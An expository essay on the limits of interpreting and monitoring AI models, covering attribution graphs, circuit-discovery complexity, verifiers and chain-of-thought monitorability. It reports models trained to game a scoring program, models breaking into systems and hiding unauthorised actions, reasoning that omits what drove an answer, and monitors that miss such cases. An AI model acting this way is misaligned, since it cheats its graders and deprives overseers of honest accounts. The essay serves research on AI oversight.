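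Many of the failures came from holding attention fixed. When the researchers asked in what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answered B. The graph led back to features active on option B but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because it had done so through attention. In another case, someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

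A graph also shows only active features, although an inactive one can be decisive. The features that lead Haiku to decline a question are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. If Haiku invents facts about someone whose name it recognises, part of the explanation is that the declining features were inactive. The graph omits those features unless a researcher thinks to add them.

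Lindsey and colleagues did not recommend relying on the method for safety checks. They saw a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that mattered.

### Agents, neurons and a change of priorities

Since then, interpretability research has become easier and its aims have changed. Other researchers can now build attribution graphs and run interventions with the software package *circuit-tracer*. AI agents have taken over some of the labelling, although Ameisen and colleagues found in 2025 that people still did it more reliably.

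The startup Goodfire has gone furthest in using agents, and it questions whether the replacement model was necessary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the original neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Research agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers then switched neurons off and substituted activations predicted from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. They could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

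The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to tell apart from a passage about, say, Colorado. It would be harder to tell passages that activate a neuron from passages that nearly do. The substitution test is stronger evidence because it measures whether the description contains the information that the rest of the network uses.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* draws a broader conclusion, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis. He helped discover some of the classic examples of superposition and now thinks that he and others misread them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he believes that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. From preliminary audits of another model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations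 are counted separately. In 2023, an automated project that he had started rated only 1.7% of neurons in an earlier language model as interpretable.

Cammarata also found that a network's design affects how readable it is. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is encouraging for efforts to build readable models, though an image network is a much easier case than a large language model.

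*Media Monitor* also reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible to some extent because they measure different things, just as a list of every employee's job title doesn't explain how a company reached a decision.

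The two largest teams in the field have moved away from seeking complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that they had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving particular safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where his team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms and now puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Another is that models have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

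A partial reading may be enough for such questions. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses the activations in a middle layer to estimate which concepts the model is representing there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy data and more reliably shows the intermediate results a model uses. It needs only one fixed table of numbers per layer, so applying it to a prompt takes little compute. On the Dallas sentence, such a lens would ideally show "Texas", but not that "Texas" came from "Dallas" or led to "Austin". Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its activations into ordinary text. People can read this text quickly, but they have to test it like any other account written by a model.

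### Causes that a successful test can miss

An attribution graph of 55 nodes omits almost everything in the full computation, possibly including the cause that matters. A sceptic could therefore object that it isn't a trace, since a full trace contains the cause of an answer, even if it may be buried among billions of numbers. Researchers who use these graphs can reply that interventions test for such omissions. They wrote down their labels and groupings before they measured the effects, and a false explanation involving Texas would be unlikely to have predicted "Sacramento".

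The reply works for the causes that a graph includes but less well for those it omits, as another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows. They studied a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores its answers. One supposed flaw was that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph contained features that represented the program's flaws, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the answer changed to "vegetables". But those features contributed only weakly to "Chocolate". Ordinary recipe features, which had nothing to do with the scoring program, promoted it more strongly, apparently because training had built the habit directly into them. Someone who stopped after the suppression test would have missed this and concluded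 that the model said "Chocolate" to get a higher score.

An intervention can thus show that something contributed to an answer without showing that it was the main cause. The tests are also fairly coarse, since researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, and they typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the measured effect of switching the first one off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Such predictions are accurate enough to suggest which mechanisms to investigate, but many could still be wrong.

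One way to test whether an account omits something important is to remove everything outside it and see whether the model still behaves the same way. Tigges and colleagues did this on a large scale, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So most activations contribute little to most predictions. But a behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens would barely affect an average over ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field set out to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, which such an average covers worst.

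In this kind of testing, simulatability has come to mean that an explanation helps someone predict the model's output, rather than that a person can carry out the model's calculations. Because testing with people is slow, some researchers now use language models as the predictors. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict the output without using the explanation. A capable model that has learned Austin is the capital of Texas may predict Haiku's answer correctly whatever the explanation contains, so its success is not evidence that the explanation is useful.

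### What gets cheaper and what keeps growing

Better tools mainly reduce the work of finding and describing parts. Researchers train a replacement model once and can then use it on any prompt. AI agents can label neurons day and night, and an intervention takes little more computation than running the model again.

Other limits depend on the model and the text, and better labelling doesn't affect them. A model with ten times as many active weights performs about ten times as many operations per token. The number of possible connections in a graph grows with the square of the text's length. At 235 active features per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has 235,000 active features and about 27.6 billion pairs. Explaining the attention patterns, which the 2025 graphs took as given, would add more pairs. Errors also grow with depth. The replacement model's response was fairly similar to the original's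 one layer after an intervention, but the discrepancies compounded over later layers.

Each graph also explains only one output token. If each token took a person one to two hours, a 1,000-token answer would take six months to a year of full-time work. In practice, nobody needs to trace every token. An investigator who knows that a model broke into a company's network can start with the few tokens that launched the attack and work backwards. But someone who wants to know beforehand whether the model would break into a network has no particular token to start from.

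## Finding the causes of an output in a network whose every weight is known

Researchers who trace a language model have to work out what its features represent. A small network may not need this step, because every input has a name and all the weights can be written on two lines. Such a network runs in a moment, but finding which inputs were responsible for its answer can take far longer, and the difference grows quickly with the number of inputs.

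### A loan decision with four inputs

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a tiny network that has four yes-or-no inputs. They record whether the applicant has a job, has savings, is already a customer, and has a clean payment record, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two artificial neurons combine the inputs, and each outputs 0 if its total is negative:

- First neuron: job + savings − customer
- Second neuron: customer + clean record − 1

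The bank approves the loan if the first output plus twice the second is at least 2. An applicant with four yeses scores 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 and gets the loan.

One way to explain this approval is to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it, whatever values the other inputs take. To test a set by hand, a person fixes its inputs at 1 and runs the network on every combination of the other inputs. The set fails if any combination leads to a refusal.

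| Inputs fixed | Sets to test | Combinations of the rest | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16 | 16 | fails |
| One | 4 | 8 | 32 | all fail |
| Two | 6 | 4 | 24 | only "customer" and "clean record" works |

After checking 72 cases, the person finds that an existing customer with a clean record gets the loan, with or without a job or savings. Testing the larger sets as well would bring the total to 81, or 3⁴, because each of the four inputs is either fixed, free and 0, or free and 1. The total rises to about 3.5 billion with 20 inputs and about 5 × 10^47 with 100. For 100 inputs, a computer that examined 10^18 cases a second would need about a trillion times the age of the universe. Stopping at the first refusal saves a lot of work on sets that fail, but the person has to check every combination for a set that works, because none of them leads to a refusal.

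An algorithm can test far fewer sets if it starts with all four inputs and drops them one at a time for as long as the approval stays guaranteed, but the result depends on the order. Dropping the job and then the savings leaves the two inputs found above. Dropping "customer" first leaves the job, the savings and the clean record, and dropping any of these three would end the guarantee. Both explanations are true, but an applicant who received the second one might wrongly think that they would have been refused the loan if they had lost their job.

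### Puzzles disguised as networks

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10^30. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to require a huge search.

The standard example is a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A solution makes every clause hold. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is fast for every puzzle. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called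 NP-complete.

The same difficulty arises in networks because they can encode these puzzles. For the clause above, a neuron can compute B − A − C and output 0 if the total is negative. It outputs 1 only if B is true and A and C are false, the one combination that breaks the clause. If a network has one such neuron for each clause, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all the neurons output 0. A method that always quickly determined whether a network can produce a given output would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, even though every weight in the network is 1 or −1.

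The class of problems that involve counting solutions is called #P ("sharp P"). Finding the exact number of solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because a solution exists whenever the count is above zero.

### The same rule in a form that is easier to question

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard such questions are for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs:

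| Question | Decision diagram | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs flip the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Does this particular set of inputs guarantee the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Does any set of at most k inputs guarantee it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σp2-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many completions give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

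A completion is a choice of values for the inputs left open. If a problem is coNP-complete, a "no" is easy to prove, here by showing one completion that changes the answer. Someone can prove that changing one input would flip the bank's decision by running the network once on the changed application. Checking that a set of inputs guarantees the decision is harder, because it requires ruling out every completion that would change it. Researchers believe the class Σp2 is harder than NP.

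A decision diagram of the kind in the table is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which no question appears twice on the same path. The bank's rule has a short one. The first question is whether the applicant is a customer. If so, the decision depends only on the payment record. If not, the applicant needs both a job and savings.

This form makes it easy to count the combinations that lead to a loan. Half the possible applicants who reach the question about the payment record get the loan. Half of those who reach the savings question do, so a quarter of those who reach the job question do. Averaging a half and a quarter gives three eighths of all possible applicants, or 6 of the 16 combinations. For a flowchart with a hundred questions, this method takes about a hundred small calculations instead of 2^100 runs.

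The network and the flowchart give the same answer for every applicant, so the difficulty depends on how the rule is written. There is probably no fast method for turning every network into an equally compact flowchart, because such a method would make the NP-complete question in the table easy. Some questions are hard for flowcharts too. Finding the smallest set that guarantees an answer is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people often recommend because they are easy to understand.

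An auditor might estimate the count instead. About 10,000 random completions are usually enough to estimate the share of "yes" answers to within one percentage point. But if one completion in a billion leads to "yes", the sample will almost certainly contain none, and an estimate of zero will be well within the margin of error. An auditor looking for a rare failure needs an estimate within a small percentage of the true count, and Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always provide one for multilayer networks.

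### Searching for circuits

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons and classify the problems of finding useful circuits. "Local" versions of these problems concern known inputs, and "global" versions concern every possible input.

| What the search is for | Local | Global |
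|---|---|---|
| At most k neurons that give the same output on their own (a sufficient circuit) | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that, with activations copied from another input, produce that input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |

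The third search resembles the experiment in which researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's "Texas" features with "California" ones. Testing this replacement took little computation, but finding the smallest replacement that works, or showing that no smaller one does, would have been much harder.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Allowing occasional errors doesn't make the problem tractable either.

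A hard problem can also become manageable if some quantity stays small. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons and the circuit has five. Trying every group of five means testing about 8 × 10^17 groups. An algorithm whose work doubles with each neuron in the circuit, but grows only in proportion to the size of the network, would need 2⁵ × 10,000 = 320,000 steps. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the searches in the table probably have no algorithm of this kind, even for small circuits in shallow networks, but one of the other problems they study does. If an auditor suspects ten particular neurons and wants to know whether removing any of them, alone or together, changes one output, 1,024 runs are enough.

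They also describe an easy search for what they call a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it. To find one, a researcher can list the neurons in any order and consider switching them off one by one, leaving each one off. The network gives its usual output at the start. If it gives a different output with every neuron off, the output must change at some step. The neurons still on just before that step form the circuit, and the neuron switched off at that step is indispensable to it. Repeatedly halving the stretch of the list in which the change must lie finds such a step in about twenty runs for a million neurons.

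The other neurons in the circuit may be superfluous, and a different order may produce a different circuit, as with the bank's inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why automated methods that remove one component at a time often find something interesting but produce conflicting results. Such methods run in polynomial time, so they probably don't find truly minimal circuits. A circuit that matches the network on the test inputs may fail on others, because the global problem is harder than the local one.

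### The same argument about brains

Neuroscientists would face a similar problem even with perfect instruments. In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) imagines an experimenter who has the full wiring diagram of an animal's brain and can record, stimulate or silence any neurons while the animal performs a task. Ramaswamy poses six questions, such as which is the smallest group of neurons that can produce the behaviour on its own, and argues that no general method can answer any of them without exponentially many experiments in the worst case, unless P = NP. However, P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial methods. Exponential growth requires a stronger assumption, which many researchers also accept.

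Ramaswamy adds that most of the animals considered have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. A person has about 86 billion neurons but lives about 2.5 billion seconds, so even one experiment per neuron, at one a second, would take longer than a lifetime. Engineers can copy an artificial network and test the copies in parallel, but if each extra neuron doubles the work, a million copies let them handle only about twenty more neurons in the same time. An earlier paper by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, makes a related point to psychologists and neuroscientists who hope that fully observable networks will be a shortcut to theories of the mind.

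### When an average is easier than a single case

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that some global explanations take only polynomial time to find, while their local counterparts are NP-hard. "Global" here means an average over a fixed dataset, not a guarantee for every possible input, so this result only seems to contradict the results on circuits.

The bank's network shows why an average can be easier. If someone knows only that the first applicant has a job and savings, three of the four completions lead to approval. If they also learn that the applicant is a customer, only one of the two remaining completions does. Learning another true fact has made the actual decision look less likely, so a search that adds or drops one fact at a time can go wrong.

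Averaging the match rate over all sixteen possible applicants avoids this, because knowing an extra input never lowers the average. With job and savings known, a random completion matches the network's decision 62.5% of the time on average, and also knowing whether the applicant is a customer raises this to 75%. An algorithm can therefore drop inputs one at a time until removing any single remaining input would make the average too low, since removing a larger group would also make it too low. The resulting set has no unnecessary inputs, though a different set may be smaller. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases that the dataset doesn't represent.

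Combining simple models can make them hard to explain too. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, in which several models vote. Many questions about an ensemble are hard even if each model is tiny, and some are hard with only two linear models. With only a few decision trees, however, several kinds of explanation are easy to compute. Three trees with 100 possible outcomes each have at most a million combinations of outcomes, which a computer can list, while fifty such trees can have up to 10^100. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) examines more generally when small explanations or simple models make a hard problem manageable.

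### How much a worst case proves

All these hardness results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can answer an NP-hard question correctly for every network, but one may still work on most networks that people use. The proofs rely on networks built to encode a puzzle, and training may rarely produce anything like them. Solvers for logic puzzles routinely handle large industrial problems, although these puzzles are also hard in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the NP-complete searches into logic puzzles for these solvers, but can't do so in the same way for the global search for sufficient circuits.

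Trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or don't have the expected effects. This is weak evidence, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. But even if ordinary trained networks have such a structure, an auditor can't rely on it when someone may have designed the network to resist inspection. Cryptographic results show that networks can have hidden behaviours that no efficient auditor can detect.

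### What verifiers can prove

Neural-network verifiers provide better evidence about typical cases. These programs try to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in some region, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. For networks built from neurons like the bank's, this problem is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

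Verifiers avoid running every input by calculating limits on what each neuron can output. If an applicant is a customer with a clean record, the bank's second neuron outputs 1, and the first outputs between 0 and 1 whatever the other inputs are. The score is therefore between 2 and 3, so one pass is enough to prove that the bank will approve.

The other explanation of the approval, that the applicant has a job, savings and a clean record, is harder to prove this way. If "customer" can be anything from 0 to 1, the first neuron's output is between 1 and 2 and the second's is between 0 and 1. The lowest score these limits allow is 1, which would mean a refusal. But the two neurons can't both be at their lowest together. A verifier can account for this by checking customers and non-customers separately, or by keeping track of the formula, (2 − customer) + 2 × customer = 2 + customer, which is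 never below 2.

The best verifiers calculate limits from such formulas and, where the limits are too loose, split the problem into smaller cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so a verifier may run out of time and return "unknown", as the busy beaver deciders sometimes do.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen tools performed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the required property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108. The networks in the main track varied widely:

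| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | classify sentences already converted to numbers | about 4,000 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | about 13,000 | 186 |
| ViT | classify images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | classify images into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | classify larger images | 138 million | 18 |

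Small networks therefore account for much of the 94%, since safeNLP alone supplied almost a third of the problems. Difficulty depends on how much of the input can change as well as on the number of parameters. Some VGGNet16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Several benchmarks excluded problems that a simple method could solve, which makes the score more impressive.

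Another test used six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them robust and easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, or 5%, and on 14% of those for the hardest network. So a verifier whose running time grows exponentially in the worst case can still answer most questions about small regions quickly. But these questions are narrower than a search for the smallest circuit, and a proof that no slight change to an image affects its classification doesn't explain the classification.

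The tools also make mistakes, and eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have to trust the verifier when it reports "proved". Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check, as Lean's kernel checks a mathematical proof.

### From image classifiers to language models

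Verifiers can't yet handle whole language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that these tools "do not scale yet to the full model", so they examined GPT-2 and other small models one layer at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on how attention behaves in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model whose neurons Goodfire's agents described, has about 280 times as many parameters.

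Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed almost 27 gigabytes of graphics processor memory to calculate limits for a network with a single very wide hidden layer. Splitting the calculation between two processors halved the memory each needed but made the limits much looser for deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights left the limits unchanged but reduced peak memory by just 34% to 39%.

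Even with more memory, there would be too many possible inputs to check one by one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of only ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers may have to try every possible text. It recommends proving properties for sets of texts that a compact rule can describe, such as all texts that fit a certain pattern. Such a proof can cover an enormous number of texts at once, but it doesn't apply to texts outside the set, which users can still write.

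## Written reasoning as a record of what a language model did

Verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, but many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. This leaves a record of their work that anyone can read. A language model can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to produce a token, so on a long enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This limit makes the computation easier to trace, whereas limited resources usually make it harder.

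### Following an apple through eight swaps

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information in a transformer moves up from layer to layer and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down to a lower layer. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer only as a token the model has written.

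Researchers often study this limit with swapping puzzles. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses one in which five items, including an apple, change places. Suppose the apple starts in box A:

| Swap | Boxes that trade contents | Where the apple is now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and E | E |
| 2 | B and C | E |
| 3 | C and E | C |
| 4 | A and D | C |
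| 5 | C and D | D |
| 6 | B and E | D |
| 7 | A and D | A |
| 8 | A and B | B |

A model that writes out the last column does little computation per token, because each new entry depends only on the previous entry and one swap. A reader can check the column the same way, line by line.

A model that has to answer immediately can't work through the swaps one at a time if there are many more of them than it has layers. It could instead combine them. Swaps 1 to 4 together move the contents of A to C, and swaps 5 to 8 together move the contents of C to B, so the apple ends up in B. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes three rounds for eight swaps, ten for a thousand and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but a given model's number of layers is fixed.

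### What writing adds

Complexity theorists measure this kind of limit by depth, the longest chain of operations in which each one needs the result of the one before. The class TC⁰ contains, roughly, the problems that can be solved at a fixed depth, however long the input, using operations that can each count any number of inputs. In NC¹, each operation takes at most two inputs, and the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more shuffled objects is NC¹-complete, which means that every problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a shuffling puzzle. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that working out a chess position from a list of moves is also NC¹-complete.

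Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it can write before answering. For an input of n tokens:

| Tokens written first | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | at most the problems that need memory of about log n |
| About n | any task that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states, such as the apple's position |
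| Up to a fixed power of n | exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, as most researchers believe, no transformer can track five objects through lists of shuffles of every length without writing intermediate steps. For a list of length n, writing roughly n tokens is enough. Writing roughly log n tokens hardly helps, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which it would.

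The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records what the machine wrote, which way it moved and which state it entered. To read the current square, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the machine's position, then finds the latest token that records a write there. The two-state busy beaver's run would therefore take six tokens, from which a reader could reconstruct every configuration.

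The proof uses an idealised, slightly modified transformer and shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The limits for models that don't write also concern inputs that can grow without bound. Twenty rounds of combining are enough for a million swaps, and a large model might fit them into its layers, so the theorem doesn't show that a real model has to write anything for a list of ordinary length. Other problems, including some kinds of planning, probably have no such parallel shortcut.

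### How much can happen between two tokens

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure to quantify the limit for real models. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable point in a computation and the next. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens. Operations that can run in parallel count only once, so adding eight numbers in pairs has a depth of three, with four additions in the first step, two in the second and one in the third.

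Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights are public:

| Model | Upper limit at the longest text it accepts | Increase when the text doubles in length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 20 |

Longer texts hardly raise the limit. The steps are single operations such as additions and multiplications, so 11,662 of them amount to far fewer steps of an argument. The figures are upper limits because the same function might have a shallower form that nobody has found. Calculating the limit for a new design takes several hours by hand. A program takes seconds, but its limits are about 28% higher.

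In November, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a refined version of the measure. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per activation vector and a text of S tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L \times (17 + \log_2 S + 4 \log_2 d)$$

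Both logarithms round up to whole numbers. With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 60 × (17 + 17 + 52) = 5,160. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years. They would be surprised if any company's secret model had more than twice that depth.

All these figures depend on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts many tokens at once and revises the draft repeatedly. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model's depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can read what it passes from one revision to the next, and 28.6 times if they can't. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if their meanings come from training on human text or similar material, even if later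 training has garbled the reasoning. This lets a company calculate a model's depth before training it, but people may still not understand what a model with low depth writes.

### Reasoning the answer depends on

A model may write out its reasoning because it can't solve the problem otherwise. The text then serves the same purpose as the paper of Turing's human computer. But a model may also write out reasoning for a question it could have answered at once, because training has given it the habit. The network may then have computed the answer before the first word of reasoning, and the text may only justify it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59 was a justification of this kind. Ericsson and Simon made a similar distinction between people who think aloud as they work and people who explain themselves afterwards.

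An experimenter can tell needed reasoning from a later justification by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose the experimenter alters the fourth entry in the apple's record from C to A and lets the model continue. If the model relies on the record, it will conclude that the apple is in D. If it still answers B, either it worked out the position some other way, or it noticed the mistake and corrected it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes similar tests on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it.

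Such tests show whether an answer depends on the text, but not whether the text includes everything that influenced the answer. To check that, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B when the remark is present, and its reasoning supports B without mentioning the remark, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. The stocking experiment used a similar comparison to show the effect of position.

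*Lie to Me* cites a hint study in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. The study tested only one kind of hint, a suggestion from the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason were again more faithful, but not entirely so.

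An answer can also depend on both the written steps and something the text omits. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a hard problem forces a model to write only some of its reasoning. They therefore recommend directly measuring monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the text to detect misbehaviour. A reader could miss misbehaviour even if every sentence of a chain of thought were accurate, because the text might omit the decisive fact.

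### Shorter reasoning in newer models

The most detailed recent measurements concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, reads Astra's reasoning and answers a question about what Astra did. The question might be whether a hint changed Astra's answer, which steps it used to solve a maths problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task.

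*Monitoring Monitorability* calculates a monitor's score by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores zero because it clears none.

Astra's reasoning scored lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and its reasoning was empty or nearly empty more often. In several tests the difference largely disappeared when the researchers compared longer reasoning of equal length. It remained in a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so anyone who read only the reasoning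 would have missed some of the evidence.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how well Astra solves competition maths problems without writing any reasoning. It reported the results as time horizons, the length of problem that a model solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. The institute could generally understand the reasoning that Astra did write, but the style was more compressed than before and more phrases had no clear meaning.

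Greater depth may explain part of this jump. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. But models can also get better at using the depth they have. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that unwritten reasoning improves when the underlying model has a lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. draganover's post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (5 December 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity.

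This weakens the argument from limited depth. Depth still limits how much a model can compute without writing, but it doesn't determine how hard a problem has to be before a particular model needs to write. As models improve, they can answer more questions without writing. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Google DeepMind has said that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative.

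*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write more informative reasoning improved monitorability and faithfulness. Nobody yet knows how well these gains would last through further training, especially as models get better at reasoning without words.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models reason without words. An ordinary transformer finishes each pass by choosing one token. In latent reasoning, the model instead feeds its final vector of numbers back in as the next input. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold 32,768. Developers might want to pass vectors instead of tokens for this extra capacity, though a model may use only a fraction of it.

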